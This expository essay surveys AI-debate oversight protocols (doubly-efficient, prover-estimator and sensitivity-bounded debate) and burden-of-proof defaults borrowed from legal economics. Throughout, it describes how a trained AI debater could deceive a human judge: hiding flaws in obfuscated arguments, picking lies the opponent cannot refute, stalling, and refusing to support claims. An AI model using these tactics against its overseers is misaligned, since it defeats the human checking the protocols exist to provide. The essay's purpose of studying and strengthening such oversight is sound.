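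The same method works in ordinary language. Alice picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, would have about an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. After enough repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can prove anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

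An expert might sense that an argument of this kind is suspicious. But that sense may come from having worked through many similar problems, and Bob may have no way to convey it to a judge who hasn't. The judge can't tell that the argument is flawed from its length either, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Experts often reach conclusions by shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, so in a debate they have to replace those shortcuts with a much longer chain of reasoning.

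Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This requires the argument to be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, relies on the argument being small enough to search. Alice has to write out every step of her reasoning, so she can't hide a flaw in an argument too large for Bob to search. She could write out a proof that RSA-2048 is composite, but to defend the claim that it is prime by ruling out factors one at a time, she would need far more lines than any computer could print.

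Bob goes through the same reasoning himself and stops Alice at the first wrong step. If the full argument has T steps, an honest debater in either role needs time roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to work out the answer. The judge checks only the disputed step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

If the judge's answers don't vary at random, a true opening from Alice always wins and a false one always loses, even if a lying Alice has unlimited computing power. Bob needs only one bad step in Alice's argument to win. This fits one of the paper's examples, drafting laws and contracts, where a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions.

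When judgments vary, Alice has to state how likely a human would be to make each one. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, saying there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. This is the version with the thresholds of 3/5 and 2/5 given earlier, so the truth is still the better opening.

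The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in human judgment. If K is as large as the square root of T, the number of steps, the judge does no less work than if it checked every step.

The protocol also needs an argument that Alice can write down and that a human could check in full, given enough time. That excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think that when experts are justified in being 90% confident, they usually cannot write out, in reasonable time, an argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson. If Alice knows the true answer only in this way, her best defence of it may fail.

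### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 prover-estimator debate, Alice no longer has to write out everything. She splits her answer into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

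Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with q sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each one a 1/q chance of being false. Alice has to find a mistake in these estimates, and not knowing where the flaw is, which protected her before, now makes that hard. She will probably pick a true sub-claim, where his estimate is off by only 1/q, and earn very little. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1/q².

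Code review works similarly. A reviewer who cannot find the bug in a large program can still say that the tests are too thin to justify confidence. The programmer then has to supply better tests.

Bob could abuse this power by doubting everything. The protocol prevents this only when Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of her sub-claims can't greatly change the probability of her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability by a number ρ. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An early version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

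The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can solve every sub-problem and her argument is stable, honest play earns her an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. Second, for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η, so the more often she opens with a false answer, the less she can earn. Bob can keep η small by using more computation than Alice.

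From this they prove that in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, she answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. This is the closest the result comes to showing that she opens with the truth, and its conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that she is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions only if each of the two conditions, solvable sub-problems and stability, fails on no more than about one question in 25,600. The limit is this strict because honest play earns as little as 1/256 of a point per question, while she could lose a whole point on a question where she can't defend herself.

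Bob's advantage in computation may also have to be very large. The upper bound on his size contains the factor 1/η², which is about 655 million with these numbers, and another factor that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims. The real requirement may be far below this bound. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so training would have to find him another way.

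The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still always open with the same lie on a small set of questions.

### Limiting how much rests on one claim

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol applies to the same stable arguments but gives a guarantee for each question and doesn't require Bob to estimate anything. Bob either shows that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her sub-claims at random, and the debate continues there.

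Random picking works because sensitivity is limited. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate. It is calculated from the values Alice has claimed, by giving each sub-claim a weight. If being wrong about exactly the sub-claims in some set would change her conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition for every such set. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight in that smallest total.

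If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form one of these sets, because correcting them would change the conclusion. They therefore have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

In the earlier example of a vote among 99 papers, "yes" is correct if at least 50 of them support a modelling assumption. If "yes" is false, at most 49 do. If Alice claims that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With a very large number of papers, claiming two-thirds support gives a total of 4. The table shows how ρ depends on the size of the majority she claims, and what this means for a lie defended through three levels of similar votes.

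| Papers Alice claims as support | How many must be false if "yes" is false | ρ | Minimum chance that the lie loses in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 1 in 8 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | about 1 in 17 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 1 in 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 1 in 162 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

A liar would like to claim a narrow majority because it requires fewer lies. If the designer sets the limit at 4, she can't claim fewer than 66.

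Li and colleagues prove that, for any argument within the limit, a false opening loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). The proof multiplies Bob's chances of following the error at each level. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this gives the 1 in 64 chance from the earlier example. An honest Alice with a suitable breakdown always wins, so the true answer is her better opening on every such question, though a lie may have only a small chance of losing a single debate.

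This is why the protocol has to run many times. A false answer that loses only as often as the bound requires still has a 37% chance of getting through 64 debates without a loss. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

The two limits together also deal with obfuscation. Suppose Alice's argument needs every sub-claim to be true, as in the RSA example. Then ρ is the number of sub-claims, so with a limit of 4 she can split each claim into at most four. After three levels she has at most 64 final claims, so she can't hide a flaw among a million of them. The judge must be able to settle each final claim directly, but for RSA-2048, one of the 64 would cover an immense range of possible factors, which the judge couldn't check.

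Li and colleagues also improve on the type of equilibrium in prover-estimator debate. In that protocol, the strategy Bob needs to defeat Alice depends on how she plays. The proof constructs his strategy by using hers to test his estimates, so he may need a new one when she changes hers. The new protocol avoids this with a fixed sampling rule, which is why Li and colleagues can call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. They expect this to make training much more stable.

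### When the truth has only a fragile argument

The guarantee for a true opening depends on Alice knowing a breakdown within the sensitivity limit. She needs only one, and training should reward her for finding it. But some true answers may have no such breakdown, or none that she can find. With exactly 50 supporting papers out of 99, she could stay within the limit by exaggerating the majority, but other arguments don't allow for exaggeration.

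Suppose the question is whether a 99-step proof is valid. Every step is correct, and the only breakdown Alice knows is to claim that each step is correct. One bad step would make the proof invalid, so ρ is 99. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses every time, even though everything she has said is true.

If she opens with the false answer, "invalid", she can claim that step 17 is wrong. The only way to overturn her conclusion within this breakdown is to show that step 17 is correct, so ρ is 1 and she passes the sensitivity check. Bob goes straight to step 17. She then has to defend her false claim through two more levels, and at each one a Bob who picks at random may have only a 1/4 chance of following the error. In that case she loses only one debate in 16, so the false answer is her better opening.

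Repeating the debate nearly eliminates the advantage of lying, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to tell the truth. If she has to win hundreds of debates in a row, her expected payoff is close to zero for the false answer, "invalid", and still exactly zero for the true answer, "valid".

The same problem affects prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it must reject such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. They suggest requiring debaters to support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check, in a language such as Lean, and to debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would solve the problem for the 99-step proof, but not for a legal or historical argument in which every step matters and a computer can't check any of them.

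### How much checking is unavoidable

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far a cleverer protocol could reduce the number of human judgments needed to catch lies. They let Bob be honest, combine him with the judge into a single checker, and show this checker Alice's entire tree of claims. The checker can ask for human judgments on the final claims in any order and can question Alice without limit. If every breakdown in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgments turn out to be, still needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 90% reliability, that means at least 52.

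A checker that asks fewer questions than the limit must leave some set of final claims mostly unexamined, and changing the judgments on that set would reverse the conclusion. The checker would then usually see the same evidence whether Alice's answer was true or false. The limit applies to each tree separately, not just to the hardest cases. Up to a constant factor, it matches the number of questions the new protocol needs.

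This is consistent with the 2023 result, in which the judge answers only a few questions, because the limit also counts the human judgments that Bob himself predicts. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to predict one for every step of the argument.

The proof assumes that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for particular judgments. Li and colleagues note that well-known results on checking computations with a single untrusted prover avoid such limits by examining the computation's inner workings. Doing the same here would mean reading the code of human judgment, which they think implausible. A more promising possibility is to use Bob's own ability. In their protocol, Bob picks sub-claims by a fixed rule, but he may be able to solve the same problems as Alice and so have some idea of where she is likely to be wrong.

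Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether Bob is needed. They object that debate relies on two AI systems having equal abilities and on one of them being truthful. The objection about truthfulness is only partly fair, since the argument about openings tries to derive truthfulness from the debaters' incentives. The objection about equal abilities is stronger, because a Bob who is weaker than Alice may miss flaws that she can see.

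In their alternative, one AI system proves its answer to a checker who tests a few human judgments at random. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong. With a tolerance of 1%, the checker needs on the order of 100 judgments, however many the full computation uses. This condition is a stricter version of the stability that Li and colleagues require, so random checks without an opponent may be enough for some of the arguments their protocol can handle. However, the method from Chen and colleagues needs a complete description of the computation before checking begins, whereas a debater can wait until a claim is challenged to decide how to break it down.

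## The verdict when neither side shows a flaw

A debate can end unresolved if Alice is right but can't prove it in the time allowed, or if she is wrong in a way that Bob can't pinpoint. Under the 2018 rules the judge must still name a winner, but Irving and colleagues don't say who it should be.

The side with the burden of proof loses if neither side shows a flaw, so assigning the burden fixes the default verdict in advance. Bob bears the burden if Alice's answer is accepted by default, and Alice bears it if her answer is rejected by default. The judge could also decide by tossing a coin.

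The burden of proof is easy to confuse with the standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it accepts a claim. Even if a court must be more than 50% sure before it rules for the plaintiff, the party who sued, the plaintiff doesn't necessarily lose when nobody presents evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) gives an example in which both parties have a videotape that shows whether the defendant was negligent, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A defendant who had been careful would play the tape, so if he doesn't, the court can conclude that he was negligent, whether the standard is 1% or 99%. The standard therefore doesn't determine who should lose when both sides stay silent, and someone has to choose the burden separately.

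### Four kinds of answer, three defaults

In a propose-and-attack debate, a true answer is demonstrable if Alice can prove it to the judge whatever Bob replies. A false answer is refutable if Bob can show the judge that it is wrong whatever Alice replies. We assume for now that the judge never accepts a bad proof or a bad refutation. Every opening answer is then one of four kinds, and the table gives the value of each.

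| Opening answer | Answer stands by default | Answer falls by default | Coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and demonstrable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True but not demonstrable | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| False and refutable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False but not refutable | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The default verdict changes only the second and fourth rows. It must give both the same value, because the judge can't distinguish a true answer that hasn't been proved from a false one that hasn't been refuted.

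On any particular question, Alice compares the best true answer available to her with the best false one. There are four cases.

| Answers available on the question | Stands: best truth v. best lie | Falls: best truth v. best lie | Coin: best truth v. best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some truth demonstrable, every lie refutable | 1 v. 0 | 1 v. 0 | 1 v. 0 |
| Some truth demonstrable, some lie not refutable | 1 v. 1 | 1 v. 0 | 1 v. ½ |
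| No truth demonstrable, every lie refutable | 1 v. 0 | 0 v. 0 | ½ v. 0 |
| No truth demonstrable, some lie not refutable | 1 v. 1 | 0 v. 0 | ½ v. ½ |

If answers stand by default, every true answer wins, so Alice has a reason to avoid lying only if Bob can refute every lie. A single lie he can't refute would do as well as the truth, and such lies come mainly from obfuscated arguments. If answers fall by default, every lie loses, so Alice has a reason to be honest if she can demonstrate at least one true answer. If a coin flip decides, honesty is the better choice when either condition holds, and Alice is indifferent when neither does.

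A draw worth half a win to each side has the same effect as the coin, since both give Alice an average of ½.

### When the two conditions come apart

On a yes-or-no question, the choice of default may not matter, because whatever proves "yes" also refutes "no". If both debaters can present the same evidence, either they can prove the truth and refute the lie, in which case all three defaults work, or they can do neither, and all three fail. Irving and colleagues mention an example of the second case, in which two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails because nobody ever reveals the coin.

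When a question has many possible answers, Bob can sometimes refute every wrong answer even though Alice can't prove the right one. In the vacation example from the 2018 paper, Bob can refute any inferior destination by naming a better one, but Alice can't show that Alaska is the best without comparing it with everywhere else. If the judge required that proof, she would lose whatever she answered. The example works because the judge accepts her opening answer unless Bob names a better one.

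The opposite happens with questions that have several acceptable answers. Suppose someone asks for a drug that slows a certain disease. Alice can prove that drug A does, because there are good trials. Drug B does nothing, but nobody has tested it, so Bob can't refute it. Proving that A works doesn't help him, since both drugs could work. Alice therefore does equally well with A or B if answers stand by default, but wins only with A if they fall by default.

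When only one answer can be true and it can be proved, Bob can usually refute any false answer by presenting the true one with its proof, as long as the rules let him. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can only guess where Alice's argument goes wrong, but he wins if he may present his own proof that the number isn't prime. A designer who wants unrefuted answers to stand should therefore let Bob argue for a different answer.

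### What the coin costs

The coin looks like the best of the three because it requires the least of the question. Its drawback is a smaller margin between truth and lies. Suppose the judge accepts an answer that nobody has proved or refuted with probability *p*. A demonstrable truth is then more likely to be accepted than an unrefutable lie by 1 − *p*, and an undemonstrable truth is more likely to be accepted than a refutable lie by *p*. A fair coin makes both margins ½, while a fixed default makes one of them 1 and the other 0.

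The coin therefore protects a designer who doesn't know which condition will hold. If the designer does know, the matching fixed default gives twice the coin's margin. By the earlier bound for an imperfectly trained Alice, that halves the share of questions on which she can give false answers.

The coin also gives both debaters a reason to stall. If Alice has opened with a refutable lie, she can turn a certain loss into an even chance of winning by confusing matters until the turns run out. Bob can do the same when Alice has a proof. The margins in the tables apply only if stalling never works. If it works 40% of the time, the coin's margin shrinks from ½ to 0.3, and the matching fixed default's margin shrinks from 1 to 0.6. A fixed default also makes stalling easier to police, since only the side that wins by default gains from it. If answers stand by default, for example, the judge only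 has to watch Alice for stalling.

Real judges also make mistakes. Suppose Bob can refute every lie but Alice can't prove the truth, and the judge overlooks 20% of sound refutations and accepts 20% of bad refutations of a true answer. If answers stand by default, Alice wins 80% of the time with a true answer and 20% with a lie. If a coin flip decides unresolved debates instead, she wins 40% with a true answer and 10% with a lie. A true answer is still the better choice under both rules, but a lie would be better if the two error rates added up to more than 100%.

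The default verdict determines which mistakes matter most. If the default is to accept Alice's answer, she doesn't need a proof, and the main danger is that the judge believes a bad refutation of a true answer or misses a good refutation of a false one. If the default is to reject her answer, she needs a proof to win, and the danger is that the judge accepts a bad one. A designer choosing between the two would want to know whether judges are better at assessing proofs or refutations.

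When both conditions fail, none of the defaults gives Alice a reason to prefer the truth, and small influences can decide what she learns to say. The judge's hunches are likely to be one such influence, since a person who has seen neither a proof nor a refutation will probably choose whatever sounds more plausible rather than pick at random. If an unprovable truth sounds right to 30% of judges and an unrefutable lie to 70%, training will favour the lie. If the judges had better hunches, training would favour the truth, but because of those hunches rather than the debate.

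### Letting a claim stand until someone refutes it

Economists have studied similar problems in court cases, where the parties know more than the judge and disclose only what helps them. In most of their models, parties can hide evidence but can't forge it, which makes the judge's task easier than it is likely to be in AI debate.

Hay and Spier assume that both parties have the same evidence, that it settles whether the defendant was negligent, and that presenting it costs little compared with what is at stake. If the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, she presents the evidence when it shows negligence, and the defendant never presents anything. If the defendant bears it, he presents the evidence when it clears him, and the plaintiff presents nothing. The verdict is correct either way. This is the same as the yes-or-no case, but with evidence that both sides can show.

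Hay and Spier assign the burden of proof to save money, since it doesn't affect the verdict in their model. The plaintiff should bear it if the probability that the defendant was negligent, multiplied by her cost of proving negligence, is less than the probability that he took proper care, multiplied by his cost of proving care. Suppose 90% of people take proper care and evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than it costs the defendant. She should still bear the burden unless what the court already knows is at least six times as likely to arise from negligence as from care.

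Applied to debate, this favours letting answers stand unless Bob refutes them, once Alice is usually right. If 95% of her answers are true, every 100 debates involve 95 proofs when the burden is on her, but only five refutations when it is on Bob. Putting the burden on Bob therefore takes less work unless a refutation takes more than 19 times as much work as a proof.

Hay and Spier support a general presumption with exceptions. Plaintiffs bear the burden of proof on most issues, but a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient has to show that he was careful, because careful surgeons almost never do this. A debtor who says he has paid also has to prove it, because he can easily keep the receipt.

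*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) makes a stronger case for believing a claim until someone refutes it. In its model, several informed speakers address a decision maker who knows very little about what they want or how they will behave. Speakers can prove only some of what they say. If the decision maker knows that the speakers' interests conflict, she needs surprisingly little proof to reach the right conclusion, because someone always has an incentive to correct a mistake. In one equilibrium, she believes a particular speaker unless another refutes the claim. This supports a fixed presumption in favor of Alice's answer, provided that Bob can correct her.

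*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows how much such a presumption can help. It considers five facts, each of which favours one of two debaters. The facts might be five expert reports, one for each weekday, on which of two TV channels is better. The debaters know all five, and the listener wants to side with whoever has the majority. A debater can reveal only facts that help their own side and can't misreport them. The listener has time to hear only two facts.

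There are 32 possible combinations of facts. Glazer and Rubinstein work out the fewest mistakes that any rule for choosing the winner can achieve:

- If one debater reveals two facts and the other stays silent, at least four combinations lead to the wrong result.
- If both reveal one fact at the same time, the expected number of mistakes is at least five.
- If one reveals a fact and the other then replies with another, the minimum is three.

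Under the best rule for the last format, the first debater wins unless the second gives a reply that is acceptable under the rule against the fact the first revealed. For example, fact 2 is the only acceptable reply to fact 1, even though facts 3, 4 and 5 carry just as much information. A debater with no favourable fact to reveal loses. The presumption therefore helps, but the listener also has to know which replies overturn it.

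A small change removes the mistakes. The first debater names three facts that she says favour her, without revealing any of them. The second debater wins only if he shows that one of the three favours him. If she has a majority, she can name three that do favour her and win. Otherwise, at least one of the three must favour him, and he can reveal it. The listener sees at most one fact and is always right. Of these models, this one gives the clearest support for letting an answer stand by default, and it works because every false claim can be refuted.

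People may not follow such a rule, however. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine replying to Tuesday's report when they had equally favourable reports for Wednesday and Thursday but could use only one. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Someone who skips Wednesday may seem to be admitting that Wednesday's report went the other way. A human judge in a debate could similarly draw conclusions from what Bob leaves out, even if told to let Alice's answer stand unless Bob refutes it.

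### What silence can reveal

A judge can still learn from an inconclusive debate. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposing parties. Hearing the parties works better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof so that the arbitrator learns as much as possible from contests that look inconclusive.

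Suppose Alice's answer is true in 100 debates and false in another 100, and that she can prove 60 of the true answers while Bob can refute 90 of the false ones. That leaves 50 unresolved debates. Her answer is true in 40 of them, so the judge should let it stand. If instead she can prove 90 of the true answers and Bob can refute only 60 of the false ones, her answer is false in 40 of the 50 unresolved debates, and the judge should reject it. This reasoning supports a burden of proof, but the same burden wouldn't suit every subject.

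*Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) covers a harder case, in which the judge doesn't know whether either party has any evidence, so a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to show. When neither discloses anything, the judge decides from the legal strength of the case and a guess about what the parties might be hiding. The default therefore varies from case to case instead of always favouring one side.

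A judge who reasons this way can be manipulated. Che and Severinov find that a lawyer can benefit from sometimes withholding favourable evidence in cases the client would win anyway, because this makes silence look less suspicious when other clients do have something to hide. The tactic works only if the lawyer has a reputation for using it, which a trained debater might acquire because it argues many thousands of cases before the same judge. Che and Severinov report that limiting what judges may infer, and how they allocate the burden of proof, can undo the harm. This is a reason to fix the default in advance, even if judging case by case would sometimes be more accurate.

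### Choosing a default for its effect on Alice

A court usually wants to find out what happened. The rules of debate are meant to influence which answer Alice chooses, and she learns them before choosing. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, study the similar problem of how courts should rule if the purpose is to make people take care.

In their model, both parties have some basic evidence about, for example, whether a doctor was careful. Each may also have further evidence, but the court doesn't know who does. In one numerical example, the doctor has further evidence with probability 0.8 and the patient with probability 0.6. If the basic evidence is mixed, the doctor should lose unless he produces more. If the probabilities are reversed, the patient should bear the burden. The best default depends on who is more likely to have further evidence.

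Without a rule, a court can get stuck with the wrong default, because expectations about who will win on mixed evidence sustain themselves. If everyone expects the doctor to win, he has no reason to produce more evidence, so his silence reveals little and the court may be justified in ruling for him. If everyone expects him to lose, a careful doctor will speak up, so silence counts against him and justifies ruling the other way. Demougin and Fluet suggest either telling courts who bears the burden of proof or having the judge announce partway through who will win if nobody adds anything. If the announcement is binding, only the outcome that best encourages care remains. A debate judge could make a similar announcement, but it would have to follow a consistent policy for the debaters to learn from it.

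Their courts also ignore how often people are careless in general. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying, and nobody has kept a ticket. A court shouldn't hold a randomly chosen member of the audience liable just because there is a 60% chance that he didn't pay. Ignoring these frequencies conflicts with Hay and Spier's cost-saving argument, which relies on them. For debate, the incentive argument seems more important. If the judge lets Alice's answers stand because she is usually right, Alice gains less from being right this time.

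Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, also chooses the burden of proof for its effect on earlier behaviour, but reaches a simpler rule. When a dispute is about what one party did before trial, that party's incentive is strongest if the other party bears the burden. In a debate, the earlier behaviour is Alice's choice of answer, so Bob would bear the burden and her answer would stand by default.

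But Alice can search through many possible answers for a lie that Bob won't be able to refute, which the doctor mostly can't do. In the earlier calculation, Bob can refute 90% of false answers, and letting unresolved answers stand gives the right verdict four times out of five. If Alice learns to recognise the other 10%, she can open with one of those lies whenever one exists, and win every time. So a default that was accurate in past debates may stop being accurate once she trains against it. If she could have proved a true answer to the same question, either putting the burden of proof on her or settling unresolved debates with a coin flip would make that answer the better opening.

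## How the judge should treat claims nobody challenges

A default verdict covers debates that end with nothing shown either way. The judge faces the same problem on a smaller scale in every debate, because the debaters make many claims and contest only a few. In the prime-counting debate, when all of Alice's counts are true, the judge tests one number and then accepts a total that depends on all the others.

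Irving and colleagues let the judge accept unchallenged claims because this keeps debates short. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only because Bob, the second debater, helped to choose it. If he had known of a weaker branch, he would have chosen that one, so the judge has to treat his silence about the other branches as a sign that they are sound.

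One experiment proposed by Irving and colleagues relies on silence in this way. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge during the game. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can expose the lie by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge can therefore believe dozens of Alice's claims about the picture while seeing at most two pixels. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play.

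### Adding up a list

Photographs are an easy case because Bob can settle any dispute about a pixel immediately. *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020) uses a harder case, in which the debaters have to give the sum of a long list of numbers to a judge who can't add more than two at a time.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of the list 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 15, 7, 11. The first four numbers add up to 50 and the last four to 41, so the total is 91. Alice opens with 92 and says that the halves come to 51 and 41. Bob disputes the 51. She splits it into 21 for the first pair and 30 for the second, and he disputes the 30. The judge adds 17 and 12 and gets 29, which shows that Alice's 30 is wrong.

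If Alice had opened with 91 and split it correctly, the judge would also have added only one pair, without checking the other six numbers. The judge's own arithmetic would therefore have been consistent with any total. How the judge should treat those six numbers depends on the judging rule.

Demski asks three things of a rule for judging unchallenged claims. Optimal play under the rule should lead to true answers. The rule should reward debaters who are still learning in a way that moves them towards optimal play. A person must be able to follow it both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and late in training, when they argue well.

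### Ruling for whoever seems right

The obvious instruction is to rule for whichever debater seems right at the end. Demski calls this honest judging and thinks it works badly.

A judge who doesn't trust the debaters can't tell whether the sum is 91 or 92, because the transcript contains only one checked pair and several unchecked claims about larger groups of numbers. Distrust is reasonable early in training, since an untrained Bob won't reliably expose false claims. But if the judge distrusts unchallenged claims, Alice gains little by splitting the list, so she has little reason to learn the method that would make her claims credible.

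Catching Alice in a mistake may not help the judge much. If the judge finds that 17 and 12 make 29, and not the figure Alice gave, another of her claims may still be wrong in the opposite direction, which would leave her total correct. Bob's total also has no better support than hers.

The judge's trust in Alice causes a different problem. Suppose the judge believes that her opening answer is true 99% of the time. Bob always catches her in a mistake when the answer is false, but he also catches one 5% of the time when it is true, because she sometimes makes a slip that doesn't affect the answer. After Bob catches a mistake, the judge should still be about 83% sure that her answer was true. An honest judge would rule for her, so a false opening would win as reliably as a true one.

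Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he has seen no argument that one would.

### Letting unrefuted claims stand

Judges of high-school debates often instead treat a claim as established if nobody opposes it and as refuted if somebody does, unless someone refutes the refutation. Every claim in the debate then stands by default, just as an answer does. Demski dismisses this approach in a sentence because it rewards whoever speaks last.

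The judge can safely accept unchallenged claims only if the debate is long enough to reach claims the judge can check, and if the judge does check them. Suppose the debate over the list stops just after Alice has split 51 into 21 and 30. Nobody has opposed those figures, so she wins with a false total. If Bob has one more turn, he can say that the second pair comes to 29, and he wins. But if the judge doesn't add up the pair, Bob could also win by saying 29 when it really comes to 30. With eight numbers, two splits are enough to reach pairs the judge can add.

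### The debater who won't explain

Demski's third rule seems better at first. The first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses, and the opponent may help the judge recognise it. If nobody says anything false, the judge rules for whoever seems right. Each debater should therefore learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

Demski then imagines a debate about the list. The first debater says that the sum is 92 and offers no support. The second says that it is 91, with the halves summing to 50 and 41, and asks the first to say where the mistake is. The first refuses, because any further claim could only expose it to refutation. The judge already expects the first debater to be right, because that debater had first choice of the answers. The first debater also uses this expectation to argue that its opponent must be lying. The second protests that the game breaks down unless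 they both split their claims. The first replies that no rule requires this, and it wins.

The joke points to a serious problem for the claim about opening answers. The judge expects Alice to be right because the game gives her a reason to be. But if the judge therefore stops asking her for support, answering 92 works as well for her as answering 91, and she no longer has that reason. Demski adds that the training signal may therefore be poor both when the debaters lie a lot and when they hardly lie. It would have to be good somewhere in between, and he doubts that it is for questions that need long debates.

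Hiding the order of the answers from the judge would remove the judge's reason to favour Alice. But Alice might still reveal the order, for example by arguing that Bob seems to have chosen his answer to be close to hers. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, suggested using four AI systems. Two would supply the answers, with one secretly marked as the proponent, and the other two would argue without knowing which answer was the proponent's, so they couldn't tell the judge.

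If Alice refuses to split a disputed sum, a simpler remedy is to require her to support her claims. A judge who rules against any debater who refuses doesn't need to disregard who spoke first.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

OpenAI's debate team was using a format with such a requirement at the end of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes it in detail. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims and may then object to the other's claims. A debater's position and claims must together fit into 250 characters, and so must the objections. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

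The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. So if both debaters agree on a claim, the judge takes it as true, and if the judge finds compelling evidence that one of them has lied or misled, that debater loses. Barnes and colleagues expect people to find this much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

Accepting claims that nobody challenges works well for the list. Both debaters say that the last four numbers add up to 41 and the first pair to 21, so the judge accepts both sums. They disagree about the sum of 17 and 12, which the judge can work out. Alice's mistake there decides the debate, because if one debater is honest and it isn't Alice, it must be Bob.

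Both debaters may be lying, but Barnes and colleagues argue that the judge's ruling in that case doesn't change optimal play. Suppose the judge sides with an honest debater against a liar 70% of the time, and picks between two honest debaters at random. Alice's chances of winning are then as follows.

| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 50% | 70% |
| **Alice lies** | 30% | anything from 0% to 100% |

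Honesty guarantees Alice at least a 50% chance of winning. Any strategy that includes some lying gives her less than that against an honest Bob, so it can't be optimal, whatever her chances are when both lie. The same holds for Bob. This argument is correct, but it requires the judge to prefer honesty to every possible kind of lie, including obfuscated arguments.

The last cell can still matter during training. Suppose Bob currently lies in 80% of debates, and Alice's kind of lie beats his 90% of the time. She then wins 78% of debates if she lies and 66% if she is honest, so training pushes her towards lying. Bob could respond by becoming honest, which would raise his chance of beating her lie from 10% to 70%, but only if he already knows how to argue honestly and well. Barnes and colleagues also worry that a debater may never become completely honest if the judge rewards complete honesty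 but not a reduction in lying.

A commenter on their article thought that partial honesty might help a debater after all. If a debate ends when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, if Alice lies in 10% of her statements and Bob in 20% of his, and every lie is caught immediately, Bob loses about 64% of the debates that Alice opens. This depends on the judge punishing lies about minor points, and a debater caught in one will insist that the point was irrelevant.

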